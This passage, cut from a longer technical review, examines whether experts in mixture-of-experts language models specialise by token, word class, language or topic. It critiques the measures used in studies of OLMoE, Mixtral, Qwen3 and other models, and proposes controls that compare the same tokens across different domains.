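| Verbs | 1 | died, falling, identified, closed |
| Visual descriptions | 0 | dark, upper, blue, inner, bright |
| Proper names | 1 | Mart, Kent, Colin, Ken |
| Counting and numbers | 1 | 37, Seven, 25, two, few |

Every encoder layer also had at least one expert that mostly received sentinel tokens. Many other experts had no clear speciality. Zoph and colleagues picked the examples in the table, so it shows that specialised experts exist but not how common they are.

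They found no meaningful specialisation in the decoder. They used entropy to measure how widely the router spread sentinel tokens over the experts; an even spread over 32 experts gives 3.5 in natural logarithms. The decoder scored 3.4 in every layer, equivalent to an even spread over about 30 experts. The encoder's scores ran from 2.2 in the first layer to 1.2 in the last, where the spread was equivalent to an even one over about three experts.

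Zoph and colleagues suspect that the training task caused the difference. Sentinel tokens make up a larger proportion of the decoder's text, and load balancing worked on groups of 456 tokens in the decoder and 2,048 in the encoder, so each decoder group had less variety to divide among experts. The entropy figures cover only sentinel tokens, though, and the claim about all other decoder tokens is based on reading samples.

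### OpenMoE and Mixtral

Experts specialise in OpenMoE, a decoder-only model that largely follows ST-MoE's design. This matters because nearly all current language models are decoder-only. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) listed ten "favorite" tokens for each of several experts. They used the model's third mixture-of-experts layer by default, because they saw no significant differences between layers. Expert 31's list includes "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30's includes "have", "has" and "had".

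Those groupings are real but cover only part of each list. Expert 31 also has "to", "of", "not" and the word endings "ing" and "ed", so a label such as "modal verbs" would fit only three of its ten tokens. Expert 30's list contains the comma, the line break, the tab and "the". The line break is also on the lists for experts 0 and 21, so it doesn't distinguish the three experts from one another. Xue and colleagues don't give a formula with the lists, but the number of common tokens suggests that they ranked tokens by raw count.

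The label should also account for word endings. The endings "ed" and "ing" attach to verbs, and "to" and "not" often appear next to them, so "tokens in and around verb phrases" would cover most of expert 31's list. Whether this label is better depends on what the expert does with "to" before a place name, which a list of token IDs doesn't show.

The evidence about particular words in Mixtral 8x7B is more informal, because it comes from looking at a few passages, without counts or a ranking. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2024) coloured each token in short passages of Python, mathematics and English according to its expert. The words "self" in Python and "Question" in English often went through a single expert, even though each took up several tokens. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, where hidden states are closest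 to the model's input and output. The same analysis found little division by topic.

Jiang and colleagues counted how often two neighbouring tokens in Mixtral had the same first-choice expert. With eight experts, random assignment would give 12.5%. Across eight parts of the Pile, the rate was about 14% in layer 0 and between 24% and 28% in layer 15. The words in a profile from the middle of the model may therefore have nothing in common except that they appear next to each other in text.

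### Testing for word class

Reading the token lists isn't enough to establish whether routers track word class in general. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested this on six models in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*. They ran 5,000 English sentences through the models from OntoNotes, a collection with hand-made grammatical labels, and gave each token the class of the word it belonged to. If "humanities" is split into two tokens, both are labelled as nouns.

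For one word class in one layer, the first measure is the percentage of the class that goes to the k experts that handle the most of it, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token. Under even routing, this percentage would be k/E, where E is the number of experts in the layer.

Their second measure is a probe, a small network trained to predict something from a model's internal data. The probe's only input was the list of experts that a token went to in each layer, and it predicted which of 15 classes the token belonged to.

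| Model | Experts used | Class handled by its top k experts | Under even routing | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 52% | 25% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50% | 25% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 44% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 39% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 49% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

The percentages are averages over layers and word classes. The probes are much more accurate than always guessing "noun", which would score 0.18, so routing carries a lot of information about word class. But a rule that ignores routing and gives each word its most common class scores 0.91, better than any of the probes.

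That baseline matters because Antoine and colleagues put two thirds of the tokens in the training set and one third in the test set, with the same words in both. The probe could learn which path "the" usually takes and that tokens on this path are determiners. Its accuracy could therefore be high even if the router responded only to individual words and not to word class. A fairer test would use words that were not in the training set, or words like "run", which can be a noun or a verb.

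The probe's input format also weakens the comparison between models. For Mixtral, the input has 64 numbers, one for each of the two experts chosen in each of 32 layers, so the expert IDs seem to be treated as quantities. That would place expert 12 closer to expert 13 than to expert 50, although the numbering is arbitrary. This probably lowers accuracy more with 64 experts than with eight, and the three models with 60 or more experts do have the three lowest accuracies. OLMoE's accuracy of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that its routers are less sensitive to grammar.

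Punctuation was the most concentrated of the main classes in all six models, with 57% to 66% of it going to the top k experts. Adverbs were the least concentrated in five. This is roughly what would happen if routing depended on individual tokens. A few marks make up nearly all punctuation, so punctuation as a whole looks concentrated if commas and full stops each go mostly to one expert, whereas adverbs are spread over a large vocabulary. Comparing these shares with the k/E expected under even routing also exaggerates the concentration somewhat, because a few busy experts would take more than k/E of every class even if routing didn't depend on grammar.

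*Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which tests an experimental router with adjustable concentration, seems to contradict the result for punctuation. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model run on 10,000 tokens of OpenWebText, one expert was the first choice for 78% of code tokens and another for 71% of proper nouns. But punctuation and function words (such as "the", "of" and "and") had high routing entropy, and the paper concludes that they don't strongly belong to any single expert.

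Part of the disagreement may come from the different measures. Antoine and colleagues counted which experts tokens went to, while routing entropy measures how evenly the router divides its probability among experts for a token. A router could split its probability over six experts for every comma and still rank the same expert first each time. The unusual router may explain the rest of the disagreement.

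### How the ranking fills a profile with punctuation

Punctuation and function words make up a large share of nearly any text. In the OntoNotes sample, punctuation, determiners and prepositions account for 30% of the tokens. Zhou and colleagues compared 18 groups of text from different domains and found only 6 to 11 token IDs that appeared in all of them. Those IDs covered 8.7% to 16.3% of all token positions.

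Ranking by raw count puts frequent tokens, such as commas and line breaks, at the top of almost every list, even for an expert that receives a random sample of the text. OpenMoE's lists are full of commas and line breaks, but they were apparently ranked this way, so they don't on their own show that its experts respond only to surface form.

Ranking by share can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose an expert receives 20,000 of a million tokens, including 12,000 of the 40,000 commas in the sample and 45 of the 50 occurrences of "Monsieur". "Monsieur" ranks first, with a share of 90% against 30% for the comma, and would still rank first by the Wilson lower bound, at 0.79. A reader would take this for an expert on French titles, although 60% of the tokens it processes are commas.

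Raw count works better here because the comma's lift is 15. If the expert had received only 800 commas, the lift would be 1, and a comma at the top of the list would reflect only how common commas are. A profile should therefore include the most frequent tokens with their lift, as well as the tokens with the highest lower bounds. Common tokens with high lift justify a label such as "punctuation".

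OLMoE's layer 7 shows that the method can matter a great deal. Muennighoff and colleagues ranked the layer's tokens by share and printed lists about families, religion and the calendar. Herbst and colleagues labelled experts in the same layer from short passages of text, and many of their labels concern form. Expert 45 gets line breaks and routine punctuation in code comments and headers, expert 49 gets the middle parts of names and rare surnames, and expert 58 gets punctuation inside chemical names. Both descriptions could be right, since they cover different experts and a share ranking would hide most of the punctuation.

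Herbst and colleagues describe expert 52 as handling function words in the formal titles of courts, organisations and universities. As with the "a" in "plays a leading role", this pattern is visible only in the surrounding text. A list ranked by raw count would show "of" and "the" but not the titles, and a list ranked by share would leave those words out because most of their occurrences are elsewhere.

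Evidence from a method that doesn't rank tokens also supports the existence of formatting experts. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B and calculated how much each expert contributed to each feature. A language model then described the features that each expert mainly drives and grouped the 128 experts into eleven domains. Text formatting was one of the largest, along with code and mathematics. Because this method counts features, a frequent token such as the comma doesn't automatically count for more than a rarer pattern.

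### Do experts divide text by language?

Zoph and colleagues found no sign that encoder experts specialized by language in the version of their model trained on many languages, though they had expected language to be a natural way to divide up the work. One expert received "for" in English and "pour" in French, along with Chinese and Japanese words for "and". Another received "of", "this", "von", "le" and "la", together with the Chinese and Japanese particles that mark possession. Other experts specialized in numbers, proper names or sentinel tokens.

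"For" and "pour" have different token IDs, so a router that had only memorised IDs would group them only by chance. Their hidden states must have been similar enough to give them similar scores. This makes the lists better evidence of grouping by grammatical function than an English-only list of prepositions would be.

Zoph and colleagues attribute this to load balancing. During training, they applied the balancing penalty separately to each group of two to four text sequences, and a group might contain only one language. Suppose a group is entirely Japanese and the router sends a quarter of its tokens to each of four "Japanese experts" out of 32. With one expert per token, the penalty is 32 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 8, compared with 1 for an even spread. The router can lower the penalty only by sending Japanese to all the experts, and the same applies to every other language. Zoph and colleagues also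 tried balancing over all the text at once, but this usually gave worse balance and a worse model.

In OpenMoE, by contrast, Xue and colleagues found that routing varied with natural language. They used the same TED talks translated into 12 languages, so differences in subject couldn't explain differences in routing. The router strongly favored experts 5 and 16 for both simplified and traditional Chinese, and favored expert 14 for both Japanese and Korean. They found no such pattern for the four programming languages they compared.

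### When script or tokenizer passes for language

Parallel text keeps the subject constant across languages, but not the tokens. Xue and colleagues note that different languages usually have different token IDs under OpenMoE's tokenizer, so a router that responded only to token IDs could send Chinese and French to different experts without representing either language as such. Simplified and traditional Chinese share many characters, which could be enough for the router to send both most often to the same experts.

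Languages written in different scripts share few tokens. Russian and Thai, for example, have hardly any in common except digits, punctuation and some names. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) trains small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages, chosen mainly for their different scripts, which make the domains easier to separate. Its reference router sends most tokens to experts by language, but it can send generic tokens, such as digits and punctuation, to any expert because they don't belong to a single language.

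A tokenizer with few entries for a script may break each character into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. Text in that script then becomes a long series of tokens from a small set. An expert that receives many of these tokens could look like a specialist in the language when it's really handling byte fragments.

Comparing languages that share a script, such as Spanish and Italian, rules out the alphabet as the reason their tokens go to different experts. But most of their words have different token IDs, which could also explain the routing. A stricter test uses only tokens that appear in both languages, such as commas, digits and names. If a comma goes to one expert in Spanish and another in Italian, the router must be using information from the surrounding text.

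Comparing one language in two scripts also helps. Arabic in Latin letters shares few token IDs with Arabic in Arabic script, so similar routing for both would suggest that routing depends on more than spelling.

The evidence so far suggests that both the language and its written form matter for routing. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that romanised Arabic and standard Arabic had much more similar routing than unrelated pairs such as Bengali and French, even in the middle layers. Shared tokens can't easily explain this, because the two forms of Arabic use different scripts. Bengali and Assamese also had similar routing, but they are related and share a script, so the similarity could come from the languages, the script or both.

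*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar routing for Chinese and Japanese in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The two languages are unrelated but share many characters, which suggests that written form affects routing. In OpenMoE, however, Japanese shared its most-used expert with Korean, which has a different script but similar grammar. One pair of languages from each model is too little evidence to tell whether script or grammar matters more, especially since the models also differ in their tokenizers and training.

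### Language from the first layer to the last

Whether experts look language-specific depends heavily on the layer. Bandarkar and colleagues studied four models using FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. Because tokens don't line up between translations, the researchers averaged the router's probabilities over each sentence and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the average with that of the English version. They adjusted the divergence to account for routers becoming more decisive in later layers.

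In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing for all 12 non-English languages differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. Language differences are expected in the first and last layers because hidden states there stay close to particular input or output tokens. A profile from layer 1 or layer 48 is therefore more likely to suggest a language label than one from layer 24.

The other models fit less neatly:

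- In gpt-oss-20b, routing differed more in the first layers than in the last.
- Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts in its first layer for every language, and the U shape appeared only when Bandarkar and colleagues left out its first two layers.
- OLMoE, which its developers trained on English, showed the pattern clearly for French and Chinese but not for most other languages.

In the middle layers, the languages that each model understood best had the routing most similar to English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and reading comprehension scores was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. For Bambara, which all the models understood poorly, routing stayed different from English throughout the layers.

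Chen and colleagues found the same layer pattern by counting language-exclusive experts. They took the experts that each language used most, then divided each expert's selection rate for that language by the sum of its rates for all the languages. For example, if an expert processes 30% of Swahili tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of nine other languages, its score for Swahili is 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63. They counted experts scoring above a chosen threshold as exclusive and found many in the early layers, few in the middle layers and more again in the late layers.

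English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most exclusive experts. Well-resourced languages such as German and French had very few, while Swahili and Bengali had more, even though the model performed worse in them.

To test whether these experts mattered, Chen and colleagues prevented the router from choosing them and gave the model mathematics problems in each language. The table shows accuracy in a language when its own exclusive experts were unavailable:

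| Layers affected | Swahili | Bengali | Chinese | German | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 84.8% | 90.0% | 88.8% | 84.5% |
| Early | 6.8% | 53.6% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Middle | 48.0% | 84.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Late | 20.4% | 72.4% | 87.6% | 90.4% | 78.4% |

Blocking Swahili's early experts lowered scores in the other seven languages by only 1.6 points on average, so the effect was largely specific to Swahili. In a Chinese example, blocking early experts made the model misinterpret the question, while blocking late ones made it mix languages in its answer. Blocking experts provides much stronger evidence than a token list because it shows that the model needs them for the language. But it doesn't show why, since an expert that recognises a language's spelling would be just as necessary as one that handles its grammar.

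The small effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because those layers have fewer exclusive experts, so the experiment removed less there. However, Bandarkar and colleagues also found that suppressing many multilingual experts did little harm in the middle layers but caused a large drop in performance elsewhere. When they raised the router scores of 22 middle-layer experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used for mathematics in English, average accuracy in ten other languages rose from 76.4% to 78.0%. This suggests that at least some of these experts are useful across languages.

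Anyone looking for experts that handle particular facts or subjects in multilingual text therefore has to remove the effect of language first. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) leave out the first six and last six layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, then subtract each expert's average routing weight for a language from its weight on each question in that language. A token profile can apply the same idea by calculating lift within each language. If an expert receives 40% of all Korean tokens, it would then need to receive well over 40% of a particular Korean word's occurrences before that word counted as evidence of anything beyond a preference for Korean.

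## Testing whether an expert follows topic or only the words a topic uses

Some experts have top tokens that share a subject and not just a form. But every subject has its own vocabulary, so an expert that receives "Jesus", "pray" and "Quran" may be responding to religion or only to those words. Its top-token profile would be the same either way, so a test has to use words that also appear in texts on other subjects, such as "the" and "light". An expert that follows the topic should receive these words at different rates in a sermon and in a repair manual, while an expert that follows only particular words should receive them at the same rate in both.

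### Profiles that look topical

The clearest topical profiles come from OLMoE's layer 7, where Muennighoff and colleagues ranked tokens by share, counting only each token's top expert:

| Expert | Apparent subject | Some of its top input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Religion | Him 100%, Jesus 98%, God 90%, pray 81%, Quran 80%, Lord 76%, Christ 65% |
| 37 | Calendar and sport | Sunday, Tuesday, Christmas, Olympic, rugby, weekends (all 100%) |
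| 43 | Geography | Armenian 100%, Iraq 95%, Saudi 90%, northern 90%, Singapore 88%, Egypt 86% |
| 3 | Family | brother 91%, daughter 78%, father 72%, wife 70% |
| 4 | Measurement | sq 89%, Main 70%, YR 63%, PCR 46%, intensity 41%, median 41% |

If routing were uniform, each expert would be the top choice for 1.6% of a token's occurrences, so even 41% is a strong preference. The measurement label for expert 4 is the least certain, because the expert's list also includes "reversal" at 69% and "tomb" at 45%. The expert's predicted next tokens fit the label better, with "GHz" at 71%, "pixels" at 56% and "cm" at 46%.

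Labeling expert 0 in the same layer as medical could be a mistake. Its top tokens include "icillin" (100%), "pills" (92%), "mg" (85%) and "generic" (81%), but also "login" (82%), "Essay" (81%) and "password" (81%). All of these are common in web spam, so the expert may respond to that type of page rather than to medicine.

Shares below 100% suggest that context affects routing, but they don't show how. Expert 7 was the top choice for 76% of the occurrences of "Lord". If the other 24% were mostly about Lord Byron and the House of Lords, the router was separating religious from secular uses. If they were spread evenly over hymns and parliamentary reports, it was responding to something else. The profile pools all occurrences, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

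### Routing by domain in three models

A more direct test uses text with known sources. Muennighoff and colleagues calculated a share for each domain, using the same formula as for a token ID:

domain share(D, E) = tokens from domain D that went to expert E / all tokens from D

The count includes all eight experts that OLMoE uses per token, so an evenly used expert would receive 12.5% of the tokens in every domain. Many experts' shares were far from that. The first expert in layer 0 received nearly 100% of the tokens in scientific papers from arXiv. In layer 7, code from GitHub and papers from arXiv often went to the same experts. Routing was much more balanced for C4, whose web pages cover all kinds of subjects.

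In the same test, every expert in Mixtral 8x7B stayed close to the even rate of 25% in all layers and domains. Jiang and colleagues, who developed Mixtral, had already compared parts of the Pile in layers 0, 15 and 31 and found no obvious patterns by topic. Routing was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers from PhilPapers, although the arXiv papers were in LaTeX. Only DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated exercises, differed slightly, mostly in the first and last layers. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its artificial text, which covers little of the range of natural language. The contrast with OLMoE may come from differences in training.

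Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on a newer model, gpt-oss-20b. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, including scientific, legal, code and web text, and looked at layers 4, 12 and 20. For each expert and each part, they calculated the domain lift, which is 1 if the part's share of the expert's tokens equals its share of the corpus.

Most values were close to 1 in all three layers. If the parts were equal in size and each had dedicated experts, an expert would score 16 for its own part and 0 for the other 15. Lasy and colleagues therefore reject the idea that experts specialise in domains that match the Pile's parts. They note that the relevant domains might cut across these parts, but they would still expect some correlation for many plausible ways of dividing text by meaning.

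Some experts had sharp peaks for GitHub or arXiv, but they are easy to miss in a plot of all the values. Suppose 20% of an expert's tokens come from a part that makes up 5% of the corpus. Its lift for that part is 4, but its average lift over the rest of the corpus is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Most of its 16 values could therefore be near 1. The result is good evidence against experts devoted to a single domain, but weaker evidence against experts that favour one.

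Both OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b have experts with strong preferences for code or arXiv papers. These domains also have the most unusual tokens, such as brackets, indentation and LaTeX commands.

### How the mix of tokens can look like a topic

Expert 21 in OpenMoE may receive code and mathematics because of the tokens they contain rather than their topic. When OpenMoE's developers compared routing across sources of text, this expert received slightly more code than other text, and a lot of mathematics. Its token list shows that the expert strongly favours "=", "and" and the line break, which the developers say are more frequent in mathematics and code.

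A hypothetical expert shows how large this effect can be. It takes 40% of formatting tokens and 5% of all other tokens, whatever the domain. If 40% of tokens in code are formatting and only 10% in prose, it receives

- code: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19%
- prose: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

The expert receives more than twice as much of the code, although its routing does not depend on topic. On a domain chart, it would look like a code specialist.

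In general, an expert's share of a domain depends on two things:

domain share(D, E) = sum over x of (fraction of D's tokens with ID x) × (share of x for E within D)

The first factor describes the text and the second describes the router. A domain chart shows only the total, so it can't show which factor differs between domains.

Muennighoff and colleagues consider domain and vocabulary specialisation "closely linked", because domains usually have distinctive word distributions. They say expert 4 has low activity on books because measurement terms are rare there, and expert 3 has high activity on books because family words are common. Both explanations rely on word frequency, so these domain results add little independent evidence that the experts respond to topics.

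The arXiv expert in OLMoE's layer 0 is harder to explain this way. It receives nearly all arXiv tokens, so it must receive nearly all of arXiv's commas and nearly every "the" and "of". If the router ignored context, the expert would also receive nearly all of these tokens in C4. Punctuation, determiners and prepositions made up 30% of the tokens in the OntoNotes sample described earlier. If C4 is similar, they alone would give the expert about 30% of C4's tokens, compared with 12.5% if every expert received an equal share. Muennighoff and colleagues report balanced routing on C4, so unless this expert is an exception, context must affect its routing. This is possible even in layer 0 because attention comes before the router.

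The mix of tokens can also hide a real difference between domains. Suppose another expert receives 20% of formatting tokens in code and 65% in prose, and 5% of other tokens in both. It receives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11% of code and 0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 5% = 11% of prose. Its domain chart is flat, although it receives more than three times as large a share of formatting tokens in prose as in code. Mixtral's flat charts therefore don't completely rule out routing that depends on topic.

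### Separating the token from the domain

The remedy is to compare the same tokens in different domains. This requires adding a domain label to each token occurrence in the routing log, so that the count table has an entry for every combination of token ID, domain and expert.

The first step is to take each token ID that occurs often enough in both domains and calculate, separately for each domain, the share of its occurrences routed to the expert. If the line break goes to the expert 40% of the time in both code and prose, the domain makes no difference for that token. Shares of 55% and 25% would mean that the router uses something besides the token ID. The minimum number of occurrences and documents should apply to each domain separately, since a token that is common in code may be rare in prose.

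The second step is to give both domains the same mix of tokens. Demographers do something similar when they compare death rates in two countries as if both had the same age distribution. Choose a reference mix, such as the average of the two domains, and use it to weight the shares from the first step:

adjusted share(D, E) = sum over x of (reference fraction of x) × (share of x for E within D)

In the example, the average mix is 25% formatting tokens and 75% other tokens. The table compares expert A, the topic-blind expert from the worked example, with expert B. Expert B takes 55% of formatting tokens in code and 25% in prose, and it takes 5% of other tokens in both.

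| | Code | Prose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A, raw | 19% | 8.5% | 10.5 points |
| Expert A, same token mix | 13.75% | 13.75% | 0 |
| Expert B, raw | 25% | 7% | 18 points |
| Expert B, same token mix | 17.5% | 10% | 7.5 points |

Expert A's apparent preference for code disappears. Expert B's shrinks to 7.5 points, so the other 10.5 points came from the mix of tokens.

The test has to leave out token IDs that occur in only one domain, because there is nothing to compare them with. This can exclude a lot of text if the domains are very different, so the results should include the fraction of each domain's tokens that the test covers. Comparing two domains at a time keeps more tokens than requiring each token to occur in every domain.

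The third step measures how much the domain reveals about routing once the token is known. This quantity is the conditional mutual information:

I(expert; domain | token) = H(expert | token) − H(expert | token, domain)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, about which expert receives a token. If knowing the domain does not reduce this uncertainty, the two terms are equal and the result is 0.

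For a single expert, the calculation can use a yes-or-no variable for whether the token went to it. With equal amounts of code and prose, the domain alone provides 0.017 bits about expert A and 0.046 bits about expert B. Once we know whether the token is formatting, those figures fall to 0 and 0.011. A calculation on real data should use individual token IDs instead of a broad class like "formatting", because otherwise a difference between "=" and the line break could be mistaken for a difference between domains.

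Like the mutual information for a whole layer, this measure needs a correction for small samples. Here the correction comes from shuffling the domain labels among the occurrences of each token ID.

A difference that remains after all three steps shows that context matters, but that context may not be the topic. A line break in code often comes before indentation, and "return" is a command in code but usually a verb or noun in prose. Holding the previous token fixed as well removes some of these differences. Comparing subjects within one kind of text, such as biology and history articles on Wikipedia, removes much of the difference in format.

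Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick applied the first step to gpt-oss-20b in a small experiment. They placed the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The experts chosen in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. A six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts gave a similar result. This shows that the model can send the same words to different experts, but one word and one sentence can't show how often that happens or whether the topic is the cause.

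They also compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 passages about mathematics in the middle layer of five models. Passages with similar average hidden states tended to use similar experts, and passages from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states. This explains how domain differences in routing can arise. But the comparison doesn't separate topic from vocabulary, because a hidden state contains information about both the token and its context.

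### Experts that are active in every domain

Some experts appear to be active whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for them using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities and ranked the experts.

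An expert qualified if it was in the top k for more than 80% of the domains, or at least eight of the nine. They kept the qualifying experts that no other candidate beat on both average rank and consistency of rank, and called this group a standing committee.

The table gives their results. Committee sizes and weights cover three layers per model. The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both domains' top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally weight is distributed among experts, from 0 if all receive equal weight to nearly 1 if one receives all of it.

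| Model | Committee size | Committee's routing weight | Average overlap between domains | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3–4 of 64 | 61–71% | 0.87 | 0.921 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2–3 of 64 | 30–44% | 0.87 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3–5 of 128 | 51–67% | 0.87 | 0.947 |

Two lists of eight experts that share seven have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so an average of 0.87 means that two domains typically differ by one expert or none. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a committee even though its two shared experts should have made such a group unnecessary.

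The two studies measured different things, which may be why these figures seem to contradict OLMoE's domain charts. Muennighoff and colleagues counted every token in a text, while Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt unless they state otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:". If these did, the study compared the same token in nearly the same position across nine subjects, and a router unaffected by topic would send it to the same experts every time.

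The Gini coefficients fit this explanation. If the same k of the E experts received all the weight in equal parts, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E. That gives 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 0.875 for OLMoE and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the reported values are only slightly higher. Measuring one kind of token repeatedly would produce roughly these values, so they don't show that a few experts dominate in ordinary text. Wang, Xu and colleagues used text from C4 as supplementary evidence, so the wording of the prompts may not be the whole explanation.

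OLMoE's middle-layer committee consists of experts 13 and 45 in layer 8. The study appears to count layers from 1, so this would be layer 7 in the topical profiles. Neither expert is one of the five topical experts. Herbst and colleagues associated expert 45 with line breaks and routine punctuation, so it would be a plausible choice for the end of a prompt.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also looked at individual tokens in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Words such as "Which", "What" and "Suppose", as well as "the", "a" and "in", repeatedly went to the same committee members, while chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon were spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax and other experts handle specialised knowledge.

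However, the test is biased toward that conclusion because it marked a token only if the token repeatedly activated an expert in at least three domains. "The" occurs in all nine, but a chemical symbol may hardly occur outside chemistry and biology, so it would not be marked even if it always went to the same expert. Calculating each token's share within the domains where it occurs would be a fairer comparison.

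Suppressing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the fraction of correct answers from 0.39 to 0.12 for layer 2, 0.09 for layer 10 and 0.03 for layer 26. The share of questions the model left unanswered rose from 3% to more than a third. Random guessing among the four options would get a quarter right, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of the subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare these effects with those of suppressing random experts or equally busy ones.

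### Experts that prefer a domain and experts that affect the answer

An expert can activate preferentially in a domain without much influencing the model's answers there. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, measured the two properties separately in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. Their three domains were emotions in television dialogue, MMLU questions and school mathematics problems.

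They identified domain experts with the score

(1 − entropy of the expert's routing weight) × fraction of the domain's inputs that activate the expert

which is high for experts that the router picks often and with confidence. To find driver experts, they changed the router's scores slightly and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. Most active experts were neither type, and only a minority strongly preferred one domain. The evidence on preference is less clear than it could be, because a high score should indicate specialisation, yet Hu and colleagues interpret Mixtral's low scores as a sign of it.

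On MMLU, domain experts were associated with "revolution", "hypertension" and "treaty", and driver experts with "what", "how", "because" and "therefore". In mathematics, "average" and "sum" appeared in both lists. The domain lists don't show that experts are sensitive to topic, because the score uses raw activation rates. An expert that always receives "percent", whatever the surrounding text, will be more active on school mathematics than on television dialogue.

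Hu and colleagues then lowered the router's scores for each type of expert. The table shows the effect on accuracy:

| | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, unchanged | 80.1% | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| Mathematics, domain experts lowered | 78.1% | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| Mathematics, driver experts lowered | 75.2% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| MMLU, unchanged | 63.2% | 47.6% | 60.1% |
| MMLU, domain experts lowered | 63.0% | 45.5% | 59.0% |
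| MMLU, driver experts lowered | 62.5% | 47.0% | 59.1% |

In mathematics, lowering the driver experts hurt performance much more than lowering the domain experts in all three models. On MMLU, the differences were small, and the domain experts mattered more in DeepSeek-MoE. Without a comparison to randomly chosen experts, it's unclear how much of each drop comes simply from disturbing the router.

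Raising the scores improved accuracy, but the published mathematics results are identical to four decimal places for the two types of expert in every model. Either the two groups contained mostly the same experts or the table has an error. The results for lowered scores are therefore better evidence that an expert's preference for a domain is a poor predictor of its influence.

### Different solutions to the same question

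If routing follows subject matter closely, two solutions to the same problem should use similar experts, even if different models wrote them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested this on 30 questions from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. They ran solutions by 60 language models through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution and layer, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the routing, and compared these sets using Jaccard similarity.

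The sets of experts for different models' solutions to the same question overlapped by about 60%, no more than the sets for one model's solutions to different questions. The overlap was far higher for repeated solutions to the same question by the same model. This pattern held in all layers. An overlap of 60% is still substantial, since two sets of 20 experts with that overlap share 15 of their 25 distinct experts.

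The result suggests that the way a model writes affects routing about as much as the problem does. Two models may use different methods, notation or formatting for the same problem, and any of these differences would change the mix of tokens. The experiment didn't hold the tokens fixed, so it can't show whether style matters beyond its effect on vocabulary. All the questions were competition mathematics, so the result limits claims about narrow topics but doesn't show that mathematics and law use the same experts.

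Unrelated texts can activate almost the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared how gpt-oss-20b routes a difficult exam question and a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the later layers, the two texts activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer the question. The researchers suspect the cause is the model's fixed way of starting a response, since removing the special chat formatting from the prompts reduced the effect.

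## How much of the routing the token alone explains

A top-token profile pools every occurrence of a token ID, whatever text surrounds it. The more routing depends on context rather than the token ID, the less of the routing the profile explains.

The shares themselves offer a way to measure this. Someone who knows only the token ID can do no better than guess the k experts with the largest shares for it, and the expected fraction of correct guesses is

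accuracy for token ID x = (sum of the k largest shares of x) / k

In the toy layer, one token ID occurred twice. Expert 2 processed it both times, and experts 1 and 4 processed it once each. Guessing experts 2 and 1 for this token gives an accuracy of 75%, the average of 100% and 50%. Averaging over all the tokens in a text gives the accuracy for the whole layer. The guesses should be tested on a different part of the text from the one used to calculate the shares, because a token ID that occurs only once would otherwise score 100%.

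The top entries of a profile are a poor guide to this average because the ranking selects them for their high shares. Their shares also vary a lot between experts. In OLMoE's layer 7, several experts have tokens at 100%, but the highest share on expert 48's list is 42%, for "compared".

### Hash routing as a control

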